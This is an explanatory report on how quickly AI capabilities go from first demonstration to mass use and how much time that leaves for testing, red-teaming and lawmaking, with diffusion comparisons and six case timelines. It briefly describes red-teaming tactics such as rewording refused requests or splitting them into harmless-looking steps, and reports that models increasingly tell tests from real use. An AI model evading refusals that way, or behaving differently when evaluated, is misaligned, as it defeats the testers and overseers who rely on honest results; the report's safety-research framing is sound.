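# How quickly AI moves from research demonstration to mass use, and how much time that leaves for safety work

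## The stages between a demonstration and mass use

A new capability in artificial intelligence (AI), such as writing working software or imitating a particular person's voice, spreads in stages. Researchers first show that a system can do it. A company then trains a model that does it well enough to sell, and often has its own staff use the model before anyone else does. Next, the public gets access and millions of people start using it. At some point, another developer releases a similarly capable model that anyone can download. These stages can be days or years apart. AI safety work, which aims to find out how AI systems could cause serious harm and prevent it, has to be done in that time. Testers want to find a model's faults before customers do, and banks and hospitals have to repair weak software before attackers get better tools for breaking it.

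A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training using a great deal of data. Most of the models discussed here are general-purpose, meaning they handle many kinds of task. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the guidance of more than 100 experts, describes a first phase of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second phase, developers alternate between refining the model and testing it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, and it can lose that status within months as other models overtake it.

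### Six stages

The sequence starts with a *demonstration*, the first public paper, demo or announcement showing that an AI system can do something. The date applies to a capability rather than a product. It counts even if the system is too slow or expensive for ordinary use, or fails four times in five, because from then on outsiders know that the capability is possible.

A *testable model* is a version close enough to the final one that test results will hold for the product. Its date is the least precise of the six because developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training, and testers may work with several of them. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a developer's account of a model's tests and behaviour, for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the results came from the final snapshot with its safeguards in place, but some came from earlier snapshots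 and some from a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. If testers find a dangerous ability in an early snapshot, the company can act on it, but failing to find one is less informative because later training may add it.

*Internal use* is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment in nearly the same way, as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. One important internal use is AI research. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), when a company uses its best model to speed up its research, this determines what it can later release to the public, and when. Outsiders can see little of this stage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposed a list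 of facts that companies should report about it, because little guidance on the subject existed.

*Release* is the date when a model becomes generally available to people outside the developer, through a website, an app or an interface that lets other firms' software send it requests. Some developers first give the model to a few users or put out a weaker version, which is called *staged release*. Access for those few users does not yet count as release.

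*Mass use* means that at least ten million people use a system, or that a company has switched it on for all users of a service that large. The ten-million threshold is a convention. It measures how many people a system reaches, not how much they use it, so a writing assistant switched on for everyone in a popular email program counts as mass use that day, even if most people never click on it.

The last stage is an *open-weight equivalent*. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can also strip out its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. "Equivalent" usually means the open model has matched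 a closed one's score on some test, which is a rough guide to whether it can do the same things in practice.

### The order varies

The stages sometimes run in the order listed above, but for the strongest models of 2026, internal use has often come first.

In the well-documented case of Claude Mythos Preview, internal use came before the public demonstration, and the announcement did not bring a general release. Anthropic saw early signs during training that the model would be very capable, and held a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. It then gave staff an early version on February 24, 2026, and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. By then the company's tests had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive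 security work.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with help from an unreleased research version of Claude. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before they told the public, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore know only when this capability was announced, which was some unknown time after it was discovered.

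Some models may never be released. Stix and colleagues thought in 2025 that companies would probably keep a growing number of advanced systems in-house, possibly for as long as the systems were in use. In November 2026 Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, described a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to do that with future frontier models. If a company keeps a model in-house, a safety check scheduled for "before release" has no deadline and may never happen. In the 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, which tests frontier models, argued that testing before release suits products that endanger their buyers, but that thieves can steal a powerful model, or its developer's staff can misuse it, before it has any buyers.

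The open-weight stage, the last in the sequence, can also come early. If a developer publishes a model's weights on the first day, release and the open-weight stage happen at once. Weights can become public by accident too, as when Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request and the weights leaked online a week later (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

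### What happens in each interval

Two dates make an interval, and different kinds of safety work depend on different intervals.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when | Safety work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration to release | Someone first shows the capability in public | People outside the developer can generally use a model that has it | Early study of the risk |
| Testing window | Testers get a model close to the final one | Release | Pre-deployment evaluation, red-teaming, repairs |
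| Internal use before release | The developer's staff or systems start using the model | Release, if there is one | Monitoring inside the company, protection against theft |
| Release to mass use | Release | Ten million people use it, or a service that large switches it on for everyone | Finding faults while few people rely on the model |
| Open-weight lag | A closed frontier model first reaches a given score | An open-weight model matches that score | Defensive preparation |
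| Whole sequence | Demonstration, or internal use if that comes first | Mass use or an open-weight equivalent, whichever is later | Lawmaking |

*Pre-deployment evaluation* means testing, before release, what a model can do and how it behaves. A tester might give the model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. *Red-teaming* is less scripted. Testers try to make the model fail or cause harm, using any method that works, so that the developer can fix the faults. They may reword a request that the model has refused, or split it into steps that look harmless individually. Evaluation mostly produces a measurement, and red-teaming a list of faults to fix. When a developer announces how many weeks of testing it allowed, those weeks also have to cover the repairs.

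Defensive preparation aims to limit the harm from a capability after it has spread. Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the development of a capability through its diffusion (its spread to various users) to a harmful use, an initial harm and the wider impact. In one of their examples, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write convincing personal emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up access. If the emails work, the initial harm is the break-in, and the wider impact comes when the criminal sells the company's files to a foreign state. Safeguards on the model act at the start of this chain. Further along, the company can train its staff to spot such emails, limit the number of people who can open sensitive files, or plant false documents among the real ones. These measures don't require the AI developer's help, but they all take time to set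 up.

The release of an equivalent open-weight model is the natural deadline for safety work, because the safeguards on the original model protect much less after that. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability in frontier models and its wide availability. Falling costs are one reason the buffer runs out. Bernardi and colleagues cite estimates that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a claim by the company Mosaic two years later that it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

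Lawmakers need the most time, and unlike testers, they face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects on society comes in slowly. A legislature that acts at the demonstration stage may lock in a rule that doesn't work. If it waits until mass use has produced good data, the harm may already have happened.

### Slack

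An interval's length says little until there is something to compare it with. Six weeks is generous for a two-week test and useless for a year-long one. The comparison needs a name, and *slack* will do:

slack = time available − (time to test + time to decide + time to fix)

If slack is negative, the safety work will not fit before release, and someone has to drop part of it, postpone the release, or continue testing after the public has the model.

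In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an outside team a near-final model on March 1 and plans to release it on March 29, which leaves four weeks for testing. The team wants to know whether the model would help an amateur with dangerous laboratory work. Its test takes eight weeks: two to set up and debug, five to run with volunteers and one to analyse. The testing period is therefore four weeks too short, and on release day the volunteers are less than halfway through. If the company also needs a week to make a decision and three weeks for repairs, the shortfall grows to eight weeks.

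Extra staff could run more tests in parallel, but they couldn't shorten a five-week trial. The developer could hand over an earlier snapshot of the model so that testing could start sooner, but the results might not hold for the final model. The team could also switch to a two-week test, which would fit the time available but would probably answer an easier question than the original one.

The time allowed for testing, decisions and repairs varies in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside testers get anything from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Longer periods let testers design methods for the particular model, fix bugs in their tests and run them again. Fixed periods make scheduling easier, but according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026)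 they make testers more likely to run out of time before reaching confident conclusions. Companies also need time to consider the results before deployment, and outsiders rarely learn how much they allowed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, would have developers state how long their safety teams had. It treats a few hours or days as a sign of haste. Repairs can then require more testing, since they change the model slightly and some of the tests need repeating.

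Slack, the time available minus the time needed, also applies outside the testing window, though the numbers are less certain. In the cryptography case, the time needed is how long it takes to move the world's computers to newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The time available is how long it takes an attacker to find the same weaknesses, which nobody knows. The companies can still increase their slack without knowing this, by completing their own move sooner.

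One question for the evidence is which intervals have shortened, since they may not all shorten together. A company could release models more often while holding its strongest ones back for longer, and an open-weight equivalent could arrive quickly for one capability and slowly for another.

If safety work needs more time than is available, time is probably part of the problem, but having enough time does not show that the work is good. Charnock and colleagues say that outside testers also need access to the model and information about it. A team that can only send a model questions and read its answers will not learn much about its internal workings from an extra month. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterward.

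Late in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. A longer evaluation period gives a company more chance to catch such mistakes. But the model also scored so high on many of the company's most objective tests that they were no longer very informative, so staff relied on trends and the impressions of colleagues who had used the model. A few more weeks with the same tests would not have solved that problem. Someone has to develop harder tests, ideally before the next model is ready for testing.

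## How fast AI has spread compared with earlier technologies

Most technologies of the past two centuries took decades to spread around the world, so lawmakers and engineers could learn from early accidents before most people were using the technology. ChatGPT passed a billion users in under four years. Whether AI as a whole has spread that much faster depends on how one measures adoption, because many more people have tried AI than use it every day, and few companies have reorganised their work around it.

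### Two centuries of adoption lags

The economists Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, took to reach 166 countries. Their *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Good records of the arrival itself are rare, so they worked backwards from later statistics, such as the tonnage of a merchant fleet. Use of a new technology grows fastest just after it arrives and then settles towards a steady trend. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, who repeated the exercise with newer data, give the basic curve as roughly

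log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − v − D)

where t is the year, v the year of invention and D the adoption lag. The last term makes the curve bend. Five years after a technology arrives, that term grows by about c/5 a year, and after fifty years by only c/50. If a country's use is still climbing steeply, the technology probably arrived recently. For steam and motor ships, this method gave arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years.

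The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 47 years, or 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn (2010) later published. These estimates are rough. For almost a third of the country-technology pairs, the method dated the arrival to more than ten years before the invention, and they excluded those pairs. The trend is more reliable. Countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster, on average, for each decade later that it was invented. This slope was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers.

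Adoption lags can't keep shrinking at a constant rate, as Comin and Hobijn acknowledge. Fink and colleagues put the average lag at 14 years for the personal computer, which they date to 1973. Taking off another 4.3 years per decade would bring the lag to zero for anything invented after about 2006. The average Fink and colleagues found across 31 technologies is 41 years, with six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. The 4G figure counts everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Some fairly recent inventions have spread slowly, with lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. Both need expensive new equipment, whereas a chatbot runs on a phone or computer that its user already has.

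A technology can reach a country early without being widely used there. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that poor countries had caught up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived but had fallen further behind in how widely they used them.

The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay inside factories. Two decades after the invention of the light bulb in 1879, only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories, according to figures from David's 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer cited in the newsletter Faster, Please! The buildings were part of the reason. As History News Network explains, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with the machines stacked on several floors around it and belts that all ran at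 the same speed. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor, because managers could then put the machines on a single floor in the order the work needed. Motors didn't supply half of factory power until about 1920. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the article, David advised economists to allow a similarly long time before judging what computers had done for productivity.

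### Electricity, computing and AI on one clock

Comparing AI with these cases requires a starting date. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) dated three milestones for each technology: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a "mass standard", roughly the version the mass market settled on. Both authors are affiliated with micro1, an AI company, and Esposito is also affiliated with Northeastern University.

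For AI, they date the breakthrough to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that turned many researchers towards neural networks. They treat GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, as the first usable product, and ChatGPT as the mass standard. They count fourteen years from breakthrough to product for electricity, and six for both computing and AI. They say the time from product to mass standard has stayed at about four years, but this rests on just two cases, the personal computer and AI, because they give no mass standard for electricity or the internet.

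Other starting dates are equally defensible. One could count from June 2017, when "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and ChatGPT. One could also argue that GPT-2 was hardly a product, since OpenAI did not sell it, and count from June 2020, when OpenAI began letting outside developers use GPT-3 in their own software.

| Choice of dates | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard | Years to product | Years from product to standard |
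|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, original | Pearl Street power station, 1882 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | none given | 14 | – |
| Computing, original | Microprocessor, 1971 | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 | 6 | 4 |
| AI, original | AlexNet, November 2012 | GPT-2, February 2019 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| AI, later breakthrough | Transformer, June 2017 | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | 1.7 | 3.7 |
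| AI, later product | AlexNet | GPT-3 interface, June 2020 | ChatGPT | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| AI, both later | Transformer | GPT-3 interface | ChatGPT | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The four-year constant no longer holds if a different product is chosen, and the shortening since electricity depends just as much on that choice. Edison's Pearl Street station was already selling power to customers in New York in 1882. If the station counts as the first product, and the light bulb of 1879 as the breakthrough, electricity took three years, half as long as computing.

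Changing the middle date doesn't change the total time from breakthrough to mass standard. Computing took ten years, and AI took the same if AlexNet is the breakthrough, or 5.4 years if the transformer is. Neither figure quite measures the time available for safety work. AlexNet classified photographs, and its success didn't show that a computer would soon write passable essays. GPT-2 came much closer to demonstrating that, 3.7 years before ChatGPT. Anyone who wanted to study the risks of machine-written text had about that long before the public got a chatbot.

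Timing a technology's spread is more useful when it tracks how many people use the technology at work, because that doesn't require picking a landmark product as the endpoint. In US government surveys, 25 percent of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984, 37 percent in 1989 and 46 percent in 1993. For the internet, the share was 16 percent in 1997 and 42 percent in 2001. For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, the best series is *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), based on a quarterly survey. It shows that 33 percent of employed adults used generative AI for their job in the third quarter of 2024 and 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

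AI has clearly spread faster at work than the personal computer did. Even counting from GPT-2, an early starting point, AI took seven years to reach about 45 percent adoption, while computers took twelve years counting from the IBM PC, a late one. The comparison with the internet is less settled because it depends on when the count for AI starts. Esposito and Zhang count from the internet's commercial opening in 1995, and by that measure it took six years to reach 42 percent. AI took about as long counting from GPT-2, but three and a half years counting from ChatGPT.

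Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI reached in two years the adoption rates that the internet took around five years to reach. That holds only if AI's start is counted from about the time of ChatGPT's release. The internet's figure also depends on the start date. Fink and colleagues date its invention to 1983, and counting from then, it took eighteen years to reach the same rates.

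### How many people use AI, and how often

In early November 2026, Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). That is roughly one in seven people alive. A month later, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* cited a Bloomberg report that more than 100 million of them, or about one in twelve, were paying.

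Many people who use AI weekly don't use it daily, and estimates of daily or near-daily use in the United States range from about 8 to 24 percent. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) gives the figure as 24 percent of adults in February 2026, when 51 percent did not use chatbots at all. In a poll conducted a few weeks later with the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found that 50 percent of adults had used an AI service in the past week. In the detailed results from Ipsos (2026), only 16 percent of those users had done so on six or seven days, which is about 8 percent of all adults. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 percent of people had adopted generative AI by May and that a quarter of users used it every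 day, which is about 15 percent of people overall.

Wording probably explains much of the threefold gap between the polls, since people may call a habit daily even if they skip a few days each week. Timing can't explain it, because the polls were only a few weeks apart. On all three estimates, most people who use AI don't use it every day, though on Pew's figures almost half do. Daily use may be catching up. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use had more than doubled.

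In a Gallup survey of 23,717 U.S. employees in February 2026, half said they used AI at work, up from 21 percent in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. Only 13 percent used it every day. Surveys disagree on whether use at work is still growing, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Hartley and colleagues found a decrease.

### Firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of businesses whether they use AI. Esposito and Zhang report that the share using it rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025, then to 17 percent a month later and 24 percent by October 2026. Most of the jump in late 2025 reflects a change in the survey question. The Bureau had been asking about AI used in "producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it began asking about AI used in any business function, including marketing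 and accounting (Federal Reserve, 2026). The seven-point rise since then is a more reliable measure of recent growth.

Firms have also become better at predicting their own adoption. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to a government working paper that TechInformed summarised. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21 percent were. This looks like planned, gradual adoption.

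A count of firms gives a two-person bakery the same weight as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when larger employers counted for more. A survey of senior business leaders, with a similar weighting, found 78 percent. Firm size can't fully explain the gap between 18 and 78 percent, although TechInformed attributes it to large employers adopting first. The Census figure reaches only 32 percent after allowing for size, so the two surveys must also differ in whom they ask or what they count as use.

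Esposito and Zhang remark that the 24 percent of firms using AI is close to the 25 percent of workers who used a computer in 1984, seven years after the first mass-market PCs. But the first figure is a share of firms and the second a share of workers. A firm counts as using AI if one employee in one department does, and 95 percent of firms have fewer than 50 employees. The right comparison for the 1984 figure is the 45 percent of workers who now use generative AI, which puts AI well ahead. That lead may be smaller than it looks, because workers can now answer yes after pasting a few emails into a free website. In 1984 an employer generally had to buy a computer before anyone could use it, so a worker who answered yes probably had it as part of the job.

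### Trying it, using it daily and rebuilding work around it

At Middlebury College in Vermont, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that the share of students using AI for their studies rose from under 10 percent before spring 2023 to over 80 percent within two years of ChatGPT's release. They suggest AI spread quickly because students could use it free on devices they already owned, and because it did the work of several separate tools, such as proofreaders, study guides and homework services. Electricity had neither advantage. Yet only 10.6 percent of the students used AI daily or almost daily.

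People use AI daily only if they have a daily task that it does well enough to make checking its output worthwhile. Whether this is true varies between people as well as between jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Since workers within an occupation do very similar work, the limits of the technology can't fully explain who uses it. In a tracker of the same team's data, Poleg notes that nearly four in ten employed adults had used AI for work in the past week, but the share of working hours that involve it has risen slowly.

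Reorganising work around AI is slower still, for much the same reasons as in David's factories. A bank whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters is like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the belts. To go further, it has to decide who checks the output and who answers for mistakes, and get its records into a form the model can use. Appel and colleagues think the cost of modernising data may be holding back adoption at some firms. There is little sign yet of large changes in employment. Esposito and Zhang found that, up to early 2026, employment in industries more exposed to language models had changed no differently from employment elsewhere. They point out that slow diffusion would produce this result, but so would AI having no effect on employment.

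This last stage may not stay slow. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year, according to Stewart, faster than the cost of electricity, computing or batteries ever fell. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might speed up its own spread by doing the work that skilled staff did for earlier technologies.

The three speeds leave different amounts of time for safety work. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice can hurt someone the first time they use it, so harm from that kind of fault can spread as fast as people try the product. A hidden weakness in a model that runs company payments matters once companies let the model run them, and most have not.

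### What "fastest in history" means

The spread of AI is usually measured by the number of users. OpenAI announced at the end of July 2026 that ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users, three years and eight months after its launch. How long Facebook took to reach a billion depends on the starting date. A news agency report carried by CTV News says six years, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. The difference is probably because Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 but didn't open to the general public until September 2006. Facebook also counted monthly users, which made a billion easier to reach than with ChatGPT's weekly count. ChatGPT was faster from either starting date, though there were far more smartphones when it launched. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026)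 calls it one of the fastest internet products to reach that size, and notes that OpenAI had hoped to get there by the end of 2025.

AI's record is for how quickly people began using a product at least occasionally. It does not show that the time from laboratory to product has shortened, or that firms have changed how they work in record time.

We can't predict how long the next AI capability will take to reach users from how long ChatGPT took to gain its first billion. Comin and Hobijn assume that, within a country, each new version of a technology arrives with the same delay as the one before. That is reasonable for tractors, because farmers have to buy each new version. But when OpenAI makes a new model the default, it can reach most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users within days, because they don't have to buy or install anything. Even the internet's six-year lag is therefore far longer than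 we should expect a new AI capability to take to reach the public.

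## Six AI capabilities from first demonstration to mass use

Six capabilities from the past twelve years give a rough idea of how long AI takes to get from first public demonstration to ten million users. They took between five months and a little over two years. The total time has not clearly become shorter, but more of it now comes after release. Companies used to need most of a year or longer to turn a demonstration into something the public could use. With the three latest capabilities, outsiders could use the system the day it was announced.

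| Capability | Demonstration | Release | Mass use | Months to release | Months to mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural translation | Paper by Google researchers, September 2014 | Baidu's online translator, May 2015 | Google Translate, November 2016 | 8 | 26 |
| Neural speech | WaveNet, September 2016 | Google Assistant, October 2017 | Same day | 13 | 13 |
| Images from text | DALL-E, January 2021 | Midjourney, July 2022 | Microsoft's Bing, March 2023 | 18 | 26 |
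| Chat that follows instructions | InstructGPT, January 2022 | Same day, for software developers | ChatGPT, by January 2023 | 0 | 12 |
| Reasoning models | o1-preview, September 2024 | Same day, for paying users | DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, January 2025 | 0 | 5 |
| Agents that operate a computer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Same day, for software developers | Meta's Muse, October 2026 | 0 | 24 |

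### From translation to reasoning

The translation programs of the early 2010s cut a sentence into phrases and translated them more or less separately. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) instead had one neural network turn a whole English sentence into a list of numbers and another turn the numbers into French. Their system scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's wording matches human translations, while a phrase-based system scored 33.3.

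All three worked at Google, but the Chinese company Baidu released a product first. It put a neural translator online in May 2015, eight months after researchers proposed the method, according to China News Service's *吴华博士讲解百度机器翻译技术* (2016). By contrast, Baidu's Hua Wu said, the previous method, statistical translation, took about 15 years to go from its proposal in the early 1990s to a widely used internet service.

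Google took two years to bring neural machine translation into mass use. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) explains that the early neural systems were not fast or accurate enough for Google Translate. The version Google launched in September 2016 made 55 to 85 percent fewer errors than the phrase-based system on several major language pairs. It immediately took over all Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day. By November the neural system covered English and eight other languages, which made up more than 35 percent of all queries, according to Google's *Found in translation*. Google had counted more than 500 million Translate users that spring, so the neural system had safely passed ten million users by November. If Baidu's translator already had ten million users in 2015, mass use came 18 months earlier.

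Slow computation delayed the mass use of synthetic speech. In September 2016, Google's DeepMind presented WaveNet, a network that generated sound one sample at a time, with 16,000 samples for each second of speech. Thirteen months later, van den Oord and Walters (2017) reported in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* that a new version was 1,000 times faster and took 50 milliseconds to produce a second of speech, so the original must have taken about 50 seconds. Listeners rated the new US English voice 4.347 out of 5, compared with 4.186 for the best voice made by other methods and 4.667 for human speech. WaveNet had therefore closed about a third of the gap between that earlier voice and human speech.

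Google switched its Assistant to the new voices in US English and Japanese on October 4, 2017. The Assistant was on more than 100 million devices in July 2017, according to Android Authority's *Google Assistant is slowly taking over the world* (2017), and on 400 million by January 2018, according to Chandra and Huffman's *How Google Home and the Google Assistant helped you get more done* (2018). Those figures count devices in every language, but more than ten million people very probably used the Assistant in US English.

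Image generation is harder to date. OpenAI showed DALL-E, which drew pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021, but did not let the public use it. Cruder apps appeared later that year. Midjourney opened to everyone in July 2022, and Stable Diffusion followed in August as a free download. In March 2023 Microsoft added an image generator to Bing, its search engine, which had 100 million daily users. Ten million people may have been making images well before then, because nobody has a full count of those who ran Stable Diffusion on their own machines.

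InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human ratings to do what its users asked. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for outside developers on January 27, 2022, the day it was announced, though some of them had been testing versions for over a year. Ten months later, OpenAI released the same kind of model to the general public as ChatGPT, which passed ten million users within about two months.

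Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released o1-preview to paying ChatGPT users on September 12, 2024. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model with similar abilities, and its app was the most popular in the US App Store a week later. On January 31, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users, about 300 million a week at the time, access to a small reasoning model called o3-mini.

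### Agents, Muse and Dots

Agents have taken much longer than reasoning models to reach ten million people, even though both first appeared in autumn 2024. That October, Anthropic showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet operating a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It completed 14.9 percent of the tasks on OSWorld, a standard test on which people complete a little over 70 percent. Developers could try it immediately, but few people would trust an assistant with such a high failure rate to handle their email.

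Meta's agent, Muse, opened to the public in the United States on September 8, 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate on a person's behalf and take instructions through WhatsApp. Most of what it does is free. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on October 21, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. The call took place one day short of two years after Anthropic's demonstration.

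Zuckerberg said about 25 percent of the people who had set up an agent used Muse on any given day, or roughly 2.5 million. Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) reported that a quarter of adopters used it daily, which is a stronger claim, because different people may use it on different days. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data from some weeks after the launch showing that over three million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and a little over four million used it in some way. If a person who opens an account and leaves does not count as a user, Muse had not reached mass use by late October, and 24 months is a minimum.

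OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, on September 29, three weeks after Muse. They can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. At first only subscribers to the $100-a-month Pro plan could use them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended access to the $20 plan on December 2. OpenAI also switched Dots on by default for organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, though some may be on plans without Dots, so the number who could use one is probably well above ten million.

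The nine weeks between the two plans were also a kind of safety interval. In Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the start was limited because Dots needed a lot of computing and OpenAI wanted to learn how people would use them. OpenAI told Forlini that it had worked with the Pro users to make Dots more reliable. Muse had no such paid stage and was free to Americans from the first day.

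### Are the lags getting shorter?

The six capabilities took 26, 13, 26, 12, 5 and 24 months to go from first demonstration to mass use, listed in the order they were demonstrated. A straight line fitted to these times falls by 0.7 months a year, with a standard error of 1.0, so the data are consistent with a modest fall, no change or a slight rise. The decline is due entirely to reasoning models, which took 5 months, and the line is flat without them.

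The result also depends on what counts as mass use. The table excludes paid tiers within a larger service. If they counted, o1-preview would have reached mass use on its first day, because roughly ten million people were already paying for ChatGPT. Agents would have reached it after nine months, in July 2025, when OpenAI gave most of its subscribers an earlier agent that could use a browser. With those dates, the line falls more than twice as steeply.

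The wait for release did shrink, from 8, 13 and 18 months for the three older capabilities to zero for all three newer ones. For agents, the entire two years fell between release and mass use, which is better for safety because testers could study real agents with real users while use was still limited. When Google replaced the voice of its Assistant, the new model went from no public users to many millions in a day. A more natural voice posed little risk, but a company can change the model behind an agent just as suddenly.

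### Which demonstration came first

The date when a capability was first shown is a matter of judgment, because researchers rarely invent one from nothing. Choosing a different starting date changes several of the results more than any trend does.

| Capability | Alternative starting point | Months to mass use | Months in the main table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Google's paper on its own production system, September 2016 | 2 | 26 |
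| Images | Tiny, blurry pictures from captions, University of Toronto, November 2015 | 88 | 26 |
| Reasoning | Google researchers prompt a model to write out its steps, January 2022 | 36 | 5 |
| Agents | ACT-1, a browser-operating model from the startup Adept, September 2022 | 49 | 24 |
| Agents | OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, early 2026 | Under 12 | 24 |

Reasoning models and agents both took longer than neural translation to reach mass use if we count from the earlier dates, but agents took less time if we count from OpenClaw. OpenClaw became popular in early 2026 with people willing to give a program access to their own computers and accounts, and Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* describes Muse as modelled on it. Counting from OpenClaw makes sense if the new thing about Muse is that it acts unprompted across a person's accounts.

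All of these dates are valid, but for safety purposes the useful starting point is the first demonstration good enough to make a particular harm foreseeable, which may differ between harms. In 2015, a blurry picture 32 pixels wide showed that a network could draw from a caption, but it would not have given anyone reason to prepare for fake news photographs.

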